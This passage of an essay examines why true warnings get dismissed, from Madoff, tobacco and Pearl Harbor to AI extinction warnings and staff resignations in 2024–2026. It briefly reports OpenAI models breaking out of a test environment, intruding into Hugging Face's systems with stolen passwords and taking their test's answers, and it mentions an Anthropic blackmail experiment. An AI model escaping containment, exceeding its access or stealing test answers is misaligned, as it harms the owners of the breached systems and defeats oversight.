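| The decision makers | Responsibility is spread out; they lack the expertise; they avoid hard choices | Staff did not understand the trading strategy | Moderate |
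| The warner | Proven expertise; reliance on data; a questioning mind; an off-putting manner | Markopolos had calculations and a sharp tongue | High |
| The critics | They have a stake in the outcome; they are not experts; they say the time is wrong | Few experts spoke up for Madoff | Low |

The blogger judged that ten of the 24 features supported the warning, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear. An official using the list would therefore have given Markopolos "somewhat low priority", although he was right and Clarke and Eddy had chosen him as a model.

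Someone else could score the case higher. The blogger did not think responsibility was spread out, for example, but the inspector general found that SEC teams in Washington and New York had examined Madoff at about the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff mentioned it. Nobody reading Markopolos's report in 2005 could have scored that feature correctly, because the overlap came to light only after the fraud collapsed.

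A more serious objection is that Clarke and Eddy built the coefficient from warnings they already knew to be right, so it can't show how many false ones would score as well. Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are true, and 16 of those 20 score highly. If a tenth of the 980 false warnings also score highly, officials will have 114 warnings to pursue, of which 14 per cent will be true. If half of the false warnings score highly, they will have 506 to pursue, of which 3 per cent will be true, hardly better than the 2 per cent they would expect from picking at random.

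The blogger suspects that many false warnings would score well. *Warnings* praises an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008, but thousands of equally competent people warn that something is wrong with one company or another. The blogger ignores most of them because the right ones look too much like the wrong ones. A reader of The Penn Gazette similarly commented that he could start a blog for every big city in the world predicting an extreme economic downturn there, and he would be right about a few without deserving anyone's attention.

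William McBride's mistaken warning about Debendox would probably have scored well on Clarke and Eddy's list. He was a doctor with a famous earlier success, he presented data (which he had falsified), and the manufacturer had an obvious stake in rejecting his claim. Clarke and Eddy discuss some failed predictions, including the population bomb, but too briefly to show that their list would have screened those out.

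One problem with the list is that it mixes two kinds of feature. Some, such as the warner's expertise and data, are reasons to think a warning is true. Others, such as a rude manner or an overloaded official, explain why people might ignore a warning, true or false. Expertise has the best independent support. Mazur, who counted false alarms as well as true ones, found that warnings from scientists at recognised institutions were right more often. The other features are more useful to an official who wants to check whether she is dismissing a warning for a bad reason.

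### Whether taking a side costs a scientist trust

Markopolos wanted the SEC to shut Madoff down, and many scientists who warn of a hazard also want something done about it. Some don't say so because they fear seeming biased. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists and experts in communicating climate science, and found that some considered it their duty to sound the alarm. Others worried that colleagues would suspect them of bending their research to fit their politics. One said that the real danger to a career was losing the support of other scientists.

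John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested the public's reaction in an experiment with 1,235 Americans. Participants read a short biography of a fictional expert, Dave Wilson, and then one of six Facebook messages from him. In the mildest, he reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In stronger ones, he discussed policies, urged people to act or called for a specific measure (Pacific Standard, *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*; Eos, *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, 2016).

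Wilson's credibility stayed about the same when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants. It fell slightly only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and none of the messages significantly changed trust in climate scientists generally. Kotcher's team inferred that a scientist's credibility may depend more on which cause they support than on whether they support one. But the team did not test opinion articles, rallies or civil disobedience.

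*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) found that readers rated a fictional professor slightly more credible when he advocated action as well as stating the facts, mostly because they thought he cared more. In the study, 996 Dutch adults read one of two versions of a text by the professor about replacing garden tiles with plants, which cools cities. One version gave only the facts. In the other, he also told readers to get rid of their tiles, asked the government to help and mentioned that he had removed his own. People who were less worried about climate change tended to trust him less when he took a side, while worried people trusted him more, though this difference was small.

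Garden tiles are a very uncontroversial climate topic. The advocate's text was also more personal, so readers may have been responding to the story about his own garden. The professor gained a little trust when he took a side, but readers were no more likely to feel called to act.

In *Politicized Scientists*, a University of Warwick working paper, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with posts based on real tweets. Respondents found strongly Democratic scientists 11 per cent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Republican scientists 39 per cent less credible. Even moderately partisan posts lowered credibility by 7 to 9 per cent. A second sample of 2,000 produced much the same results. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic scientists about equally but trusted Republican ones less, while Republicans generally preferred moderately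 Republican scientists.

The scientist in Kotcher's study supported a policy, whereas the posts in the Warwick study revealed which party a scientist favoured. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports another experiment on party politics. When participants learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president, his opponents trusted it less, while his supporters' trust rose little or not at all. A scientist who endorses a candidate can therefore lose trust among the candidate's opponents without gaining much among supporters.

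The form of a scientist's advocacy also affects their credibility. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, asked 491 Americans to compare an environmental scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. The activist seemed slightly less competent, but people agreed with both about equally. In a second study, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested while trying to block trains. The loss of credibility was larger, and people also trusted other scientists in the field slightly less.

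| What the scientist did | Compared with | Effect on the scientist's credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Called for limits on coal-plant emissions (Kotcher and colleagues) | Reporting a finding | No significant change |
| Called for more nuclear power plants (Kotcher and colleagues) | Reporting a finding | Slight loss |
| Called for greener gardens (van Sebille and colleagues) | A neutral text | Slight gain |
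| Attended rallies and wrote to politicians (Thürmer and colleagues) | Public lectures and media work | Competence 5.44 against 5.65 out of 7 |
| Was arrested at a protest (Thürmer and colleagues) | Teaching and research | Findings 6.71 against 8.15 out of 10 |
| Posted strongly Democratic views (Alabrese and colleagues) | Neutral posts | 11% loss |
| Posted strongly Republican views (Alabrese and colleagues) | Neutral posts | 39% loss |

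Together, the results suggest that scientists can warn of a danger and support a common remedy with little loss of credibility. They lose more if they break the law or show loyalty to a party, though party loyalty hurts them mainly among people on the other side. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* describes a 2026 review of the research that reached a similar view. The review found no consistent evidence that advocacy helps or harms credibility, and any effects were usually modest.

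Some findings are not fully consistent with the rest. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large experiment on trust in climate scientists, cites a 2020 study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no sign among 2,856 Americans that a scientist lost credibility by joining a protest. But they compared that scientist with one who only endorsed the protest, so both had taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues showed every participant both an activist and a non-activist, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in a newspaper.

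The people in the experiments also gave their opinions of a stranger minutes after reading a few paragraphs. A scientist such as James Hansen has been in public life for decades, and opponents have had time to attack his motives. In real disputes, people also hear from those who would lose money if everyone believed the warning.

### How the tobacco industry manufactured doubt

In 1950, research teams in Britain and the United States reported that people with lung cancer were far more likely to be heavy smokers than people without it. In 1953, the American researcher Ernst Wynder and his colleagues produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on the skin of mice. That December the heads of the major American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton.

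The firm advised the companies to pay for research instead of simply denying the charge. In January 1954 the companies announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It promised that they would put people's health above every other consideration. They jointly financed the committee, which together with its successor awarded roughly $300 million in grants over four decades. Much of the money went to respectable research on genetics, viruses and the basic biology of cancer, which could suggest other causes of the disease but was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused it.

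The cigarette companies also needed a spokesman whom people would trust. They chose Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist who had led the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Little believed that heredity largely determined who got cancer, so he could sincerely say that the case against smoking was unproven. Hill & Knowlton collected similar statements from other doctors and scientists and sent them to more than 170,000 physicians. Journalists who wanted to cover both sides could now quote a scientist who doubted the case against smoking.

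The industry's representatives then demanded proof that no ethical study could provide. They said that surveys of smokers showed only a statistical association, that mice were not people, and that nobody had explained how smoke turned a healthy cell into a cancerous one. Each point was true, but the surveys, the animal tests and later studies of smokers' lungs all indicated that smoking caused cancer. Only an experiment in which researchers made people smoke for decades could have satisfied every demand.

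Many scientists inside the tobacco companies had accepted the evidence. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research in February 1953 and wrote that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. British tobacco scientists who toured American laboratories in 1958 reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused the disease. An executive at another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo explaining the strategy.

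Americans bought 369 billion cigarettes in 1954, the year of the Frank Statement, and 488 billion in 1961. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, did not officially conclude that smoking caused lung cancer in men until January 1964. Cigarette packets carried a mild warning from 1966, and broadcasters stopped running cigarette advertisements in 1971. The main companies kept disputing the link in public until the late 1990s.

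The tobacco companies' campaign caused only part of the delay. Smokers were addicted, tobacco-growing states had powerful members of Congress, and governments collected large sums in tobacco tax. In Britain, the Medical Research Council declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957, but the government did not ban cigarette advertisements on television until 1965. Still, the companies gained time as long as smokers and politicians thought that scientists disagreed, even if nobody was convinced that smoking was safe.

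### How to tell manufactured doubt from honest dissent

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that a small group of scientists helped spread similar doubt about acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke and global warming. The psychologist John Staddon replied that this kind of accusation lets people dismiss critics without answering them. In *Fact vs. Passion*, he points out that the scientific consensus has often been wrong, and complains that people on the "wrong" side of the smoking debate are "routinely demonized".

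Staddon's main example is a 2003 study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat of about 35,000 Californians who had never smoked. They found no significant link between being married to a smoker and dying of lung cancer or heart disease. Staddon says critics paid more attention to the study's funding, some of which came from the tobacco industry, than to its methods. He also objects that Oreskes and Conway left the study out.

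Staddon is right that funding does not refute a result. Exxon's scientists accurately projected global warming, and a financial motive can lead people to raise alarm as well as to reassure, as critics of AI companies allege. But he goes too far in concluding that the harm from second-hand smoke is trivial. In 2006 the Surgeon General estimated that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 per cent. Enstrom and Kabat's margin of error for women ran from a 28 per cent reduction in risk to a 37 per cent increase, so their data were compatible with that estimate. They also judged exposure mainly by whether people's spouses smoked, at a time when many offices and restaurants were full of smoke, which would have made a real effect harder to detect. They wrote that they could not rule out a small effect.

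An earlier dispute shows how honest dissent can help science. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued in the 1950s that a genetic trait might make people both want to smoke and more likely to get cancer. He was a paid adviser to British tobacco manufacturers, but he had named an alternative that others could test. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues at American research institutions answered him with a simple calculation. If a hidden trait explains all of the extra risk among smokers, then:

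share of smokers with the trait / share of non-smokers with the trait ≥ smokers' risk / non-smokers' risk

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For an inherited trait to explain this, as Fisher suggested, it had to be at least nine times as common among smokers. That would be impossible if more than 11 per cent of non-smokers had the trait, even if every smoker had it. Nobody had found a trait that came close to meeting this condition. Fisher's objection led to a better argument against smoking, whereas the industry's spokespeople kept saying the case was unproven for decades after scientists had answered him.

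A sceptic's behaviour over time is therefore a better guide to his honesty than who pays him. An honest sceptic can say what evidence would change his mind, and does not demand different evidence once he has it. He should also be as strict about reassuring claims as about alarming ones. A company fails this test if it requires proof of the mechanism before admitting harm but advertises its product as safe without any proof, much as Grünenthal did with thalidomide.

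The strongest evidence that a company is manufacturing doubt is that it says one thing in private and another in public, but outsiders rarely see this in time. Most of the tobacco industry's internal papers emerged through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s, and a federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. Until such papers appear, it is safer to judge each objection on its merits while asking who organised it. Some of the scientists who took the industry's money believed what they said, and the companies took advantage of this.

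### The belief that what has never happened will not

Officials can also dismiss a true warning when nobody is trying to mislead them. Clarke and Eddy count the belief that an unprecedented event will not happen among the most powerful reasons for ignoring experts. One of their cases is the March 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, which began when a tsunami flooded the power station. Two years earlier, the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura had told a government panel that a giant wave had struck that part of the coast in 869, and that the plant owner's safety review had not properly accounted for it. The company answered that the earthquake behind the 869 wave had done little recorded damage.

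Personal experience is a poor guide to such rare events. If a wave that large comes on average once in a thousand years, the chance of one during a power station's forty-year life is about 4 per cent (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). That is alarming for a nuclear reactor, but it also means 96 out of 100 engineers could spend forty years at such a station without seeing one. Their experience would seem to confirm that the sea wall was high enough.

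Another company had built the Onagawa power station further up the same coast, closer to the earthquake. One of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, had insisted on a high site because he knew about the wave of 869. The station stood nearly 15 metres above sea level and survived a wave of about 13 metres. Bayesian Investor was disappointed that Clarke and Eddy explained so little about why one warning worked and others did not, beyond the successful warner's confidence. Timing may have helped, because Hirai spoke up before construction, when raising the site was much cheaper than it would have been for a finished plant.

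The belief that an unprecedented disaster will not happen this year is usually correct, which makes it hard to give up. An official who prepared for every such disaster would run out of money. But officials make a mistake when they use the lack of a precedent to dismiss new evidence, such as the layers of sand that the tsunami of 869 left far inland.

### Responsibility spread over many offices

When several offices could act on a warning, each may assume that another will. Markopolos took his evidence to the SEC's Boston office, but Madoff's firm was in New York, and staff in Washington ran their own examination. No single person had to explain why the agency had not checked whether Madoff's trades were real.

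Clarke and Eddy propose a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no department is dealing with. Garber doubts that lack of attention is the main problem. He notes that agencies already employ experts on pandemics, asteroids and rising seas, but that these experts are short of money. Spending, he says, depends on who has power and what they gain by acting. A new office could pass on a warning like Markopolos's, but someone would still need the authority and incentive to investigate.

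### True signals among false ones

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined what Americans knew before Japan attacked their Pacific fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Officials had a great deal of information but failed to anticipate the attack. American codebreakers were reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages. In September, the Japanese government had asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. In hindsight this looks like preparation for an air raid.

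Wohlstetter called such clues "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise". Tokyo was also asking its agents about ships in Manila, Panama and other ports, so the question about Pearl Harbor did not stand out. Many other reports correctly pointed to attacks in South-East Asia. She concluded that officials failed to anticipate the attack because they had too much irrelevant material, and that a signal becomes clear only after the event, when people know which facts to look for.

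Noise also affected decisions on the last morning. More than an hour before the bombing, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Commanders had received false submarine reports before, so they waited for confirmation. Shortly after seven o'clock, radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching, but the officer they told was expecting American bombers from California. The army and navy commanders in Hawaii had each wrongly assumed that the other's forces were on a fuller alert.

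Wohlstetter's account explains why Markopolos may have seemed less remarkable in 2005 than he does now. The SEC constantly receives accusations, many from competitors, cranks and disappointed investors. But this only partly excuses the SEC, because failing to check a signal as strong as his was poor work. His submission named Madoff, listed 29 reasons for suspicion and suggested whom to telephone, while nobody in Hawaii had a warning that specific before the attack.

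### Betts on why failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that no reform could end intelligence failures. He found that the leaders who received warnings made the decisive mistakes most often, analysts sometimes, and the people who collected information seldom. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and busy leaders interpret it in light of what they already believe.

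Betts mainly argued that each remedy creates a new problem. If analysts always present the worst case, they will produce many false alarms, and leaders will stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual. Merging offices gives someone clear responsibility but removes rival opinions, and adding offices does the reverse. Reforms adopted after a disaster also tend to decay as memories fade and routine returns.

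In May 1973 the Israeli army called up reservists because it feared an Egyptian attack, but none came. Egyptian troops gathered again that autumn, and Israeli intelligence judged until almost the last moment that war was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The cost of the May call-up had made leaders more reluctant to order another, though overconfidence in a theory about Egypt's intentions probably mattered more.

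Like Clarke and Eddy, Betts drew mainly on famous cases, which tend to leave out successful warnings because those attract less notice. His argument is more cautious than theirs because he did not claim to know how to pick out the true warnings. He recommended that leaders expect to be surprised and prepare so that a missed warning does less damage. His conclusion still allows that some failures were avoidable. Ambiguous evidence and limited attention make some failures inevitable, but the SEC could have exposed Madoff in 2006 by checking one account.

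## How warnings about AI have been made and received

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction cannot point officials to anything as easy to check as the account Markopolos could name for the SEC, because the systems they fear do not exist yet. They have argued from theory, forecasts and, more recently, the behaviour of models in tests. Public reaction has varied much more than the warnings have.

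### Early writers and the letters of 2023

In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a fast machine in time, so they should make sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described how a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on, a process researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000, so one of the field's earliest forecasts was wrong about the date.

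The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider public with *Superintelligence* (2014). The idea became a political subject in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The open letter asking for a six-month pause appeared that March. One signer, Elon Musk, had registered a new AI company the same month, which gave critics a reason to doubt his motives. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk followed in May. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

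Hinton left Google in early May so that he could speak freely about the danger. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. But Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that 10 per cent within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk was above 50 per cent. These are personal judgements, and they vary too widely for any one of them to be treated as a measurement.

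### Warnings from inside the companies

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had led the company's work on controlling superhuman AI together. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, had left shortly before and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

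That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about such promises. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements, they said, stopped employees from speaking. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, The Hill reported.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril", but few people outside the field noticed.

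Five months later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. The models used stolen passwords and other security weaknesses to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the security test they were sitting. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the company had paused its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

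A week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and numbered 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan that the signers he knew wanted the ability to pause development rather than a pause itself.

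Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints a count showing that 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind had signed the letter on the first evening. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. They are also weak evidence of what non-signers think, since organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people and employees can have many reasons for not signing.

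### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press.

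| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Work | Led safety research at OpenAI | Safeguards at Anthropic | Pretraining at Anthropic |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million | 169 million |

The figure for Coxon covers only his first post. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces the post with 167 million views by about 12 September, and *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces it with 169 million a few days later. The third post had 24.1 million views by 10 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes the posts as "seen by 100 million people", but X counts views, and one person can view a post many times.

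Coxon was also the least senior of the three and had never worked on safety. He had joined Anthropic only that summer, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer said he was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon left two months before his Anthropic stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Giving up the options is evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

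### Why this warning spread

The software blogger paddo argues in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Coxon's posts spread because his colleagues confirmed them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied within 90 minutes. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

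The view counts give this explanation some support. By 10 September, Hubinger's reply quoting Coxon's third post had 40.2 million views, while the post itself had 24.1 million, according to the copies in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Many people must therefore have seen the claim in Hubinger's reply, which confirmed it. But some of the confirmation was a result of the publicity. Sixteen hours after Coxon's first post, when it was already news, Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote that his view was common among her peers. Paddo also exaggerates in saying that companies had stayed silent about earlier resignations. In 2024, Altman publicly replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", though he did not estimate the chance of extinction.

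Lichtenberg stresses public anger over data centres, which use a lot of electricity. Several pollsters found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about higher electricity rates. Hinton could not draw on this anger in 2023, and it was only beginning to form when Sharma resigned.

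Yet people can hate data centres without fearing extinction. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the technology critic Paris Marx at a book talk why the two groups of protesters had so little to do with each other. The audience laughed at the question. Anger at the industry may have made people more willing to believe that its executives were reckless, which was half of Coxon's message.

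The July incident probably helped too. Some state legislators were evidently alarmed before anyone had heard of Coxon. On 3 September, five days before he resigned, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the behaviour of recent AI agents "a warning shot to us all".

Comparing September with July helps separate these explanations. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were far more senior than Coxon, they spoke a week after the Hugging Face incident, and opposition to data centres was already strong. But Lichtenberg found that none of the earlier warnings had produced a political response like the one in September, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Since the incident and the opposition to data centres were present both times, they cannot by themselves explain the difference. The main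 change was in the form of the warning. The July signers used careful language about governance tools, whereas Coxon said plainly that people might die, and a senior colleague agreed and gave a number.

The resignations were less alike than the comparison of views suggests. Leike complained about his company's priorities and Sharma about the state of the world, so neither gave newspapers a headline as blunt as Coxon's. The *Wall Street Journal* also helped Coxon by publishing an article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, sees signs of a "coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. People who want an audience often give newspapers advance notice, and doing so has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

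### Cascades

Luck may have mattered more than any of these explanations suggests. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, and so repeat it to others. Some people also repeat the claim, or hide their doubts, to protect their reputations. Both true and false claims can spread this way, and Lichtenberg concludes that the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton. In Mazur's count of old health warnings, heavily publicised warnings were no more likely to be true than others.

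A related model shows how little a crowd's agreement can mean. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning. Each has private evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time and can see what everyone before her decided. If the earlier decisions and her own evidence cancel out, she follows her own evidence. But once believers outnumber disbelievers by two, the next person will believe the warning whatever her own evidence suggests, and so will everyone after her. The same happens in reverse if disbelievers get two ahead. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is:

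0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 31%

If a thousand people instead judged independently, the majority would almost never be wrong. In a cascade, the thousandth believer adds no information.

Unlike those later believers, Coxon's colleagues knew the companies from the inside. Mowshowitz called their replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already think once others have made it safe to do so. The replies are good evidence for what Coxon said about the beliefs of AI researchers, but weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because people who read the same papers and talk to each other do not form their opinions independently.

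Some people try to start cascades on purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that AI safety groups were paying and training online video makers to cover the subject. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI, said that his video on an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and that it then drew 10 million views. The title had some basis, since he took the word from a detail in Anthropic's paper. But a campaigner who chooses words by how many views they attract will tend to exaggerate over time, even if he never says anything false.

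### The smoke-filled room

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would make alarm about AI generally respectable in time. He began with an experiment, published by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students completed a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

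When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky explains this by saying that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person stays calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

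He thought advanced AI would have no such alarm, because people would always be able to explain away the signs. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned mainly that a machine could play chess without being generally intelligent. He also thought the public could not rely on experts to say when advanced AI was near. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

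At a conference, after a panel of leading AI researchers had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far away, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out model of progress. The *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, quotes his advice to act despite the uncertainty, because people who waited would act too late or not at all.

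Yudkowsky's historical examples all come from technologies that arrived sooner than an expert expected. Many forecasts about AI, including Good's forecast of a superhuman machine by 2000, have instead been too early. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when a technology really was fifty years away. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that experts cannot tell those cases from ones where the technology is close.

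Katja Grace (2021) disputed the comparison, pointing out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, and some diners had reportedly been reluctant to leave their meals. If alarms do not reliably free people from embarrassment about reacting, the lack of one for AI matters less.

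She expects concern to grow gradually instead. Evidence accumulates, people argue, and a few brave people speak early at the risk of looking silly, which makes it easier for the next person to speak. She agrees that fear of embarrassment slows this down and that the process may be too slow for AI. But she thinks people should work on reducing the embarrassment rather than assume that nobody can act until there is a clear alarm.

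### Whether September 2026 was a fire alarm

Some of what happened in September resembles the moment that Yudkowsky said would never come. Employees who had kept quiet said in public that they were afraid, and senators of both parties took them seriously. Zeteo asked why the employees had waited so long. Plausible reasons include fear of looking foolish, loyalty, confidentiality agreements and salaries.

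The trigger, however, was a person and not a breakthrough in AI, which fits Grace's account better. Concern had also been building for years through Hinton's departure, the letters, the earlier resignations and the July incident. But Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would remain open to dispute. On 23 November the psychologist Steven Pinker published a long sceptical essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and Wennerberg wrote that month that few people outside a small community took the prophets of doom very seriously.

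The software engineer Bryan Cantrill thinks the danger lay in the reaction. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) recalls that as a student he and some friends walked into a crowded computer room and falsely announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran from the room, and the students could not calm them down. This was the reverse of the smoke experiment, because each person's panic confirmed everyone else's. Groups can evidently underreact or overreact, so a crowd's calm or panic reveals little about the danger. The comparison is unfair to Coxon in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus.

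Embarrassment was only one of the obstacles, and perhaps not the largest. Even if September did remove it, the companies kept building. Amodei told CNN that he largely agreed with Coxon, who had said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. But the day before, Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. A student who leaves the smoke-filled room loses nothing if the others stay, but a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, and the danger remains. Each company may therefore continue even though all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the headline of the Axios report.

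### The dispute over motive

Many critics doubt that the warnings are made in good faith, or at least think they serve the companies. The science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people cannot understand, and that a product that might destroy humanity makes its inventors look even more important. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that people who make the technology must know best. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the warnings returned to the news just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

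The blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks the risk is real, answered such charges in October. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists three motives that people ascribe to the companies: advertising the power of their products, distracting attention from present harms, and persuading governments to keep smaller competitors out. Alexander thinks all three theories are false.

His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which over half estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Hinton and Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, have become campaigners. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he is not worried.

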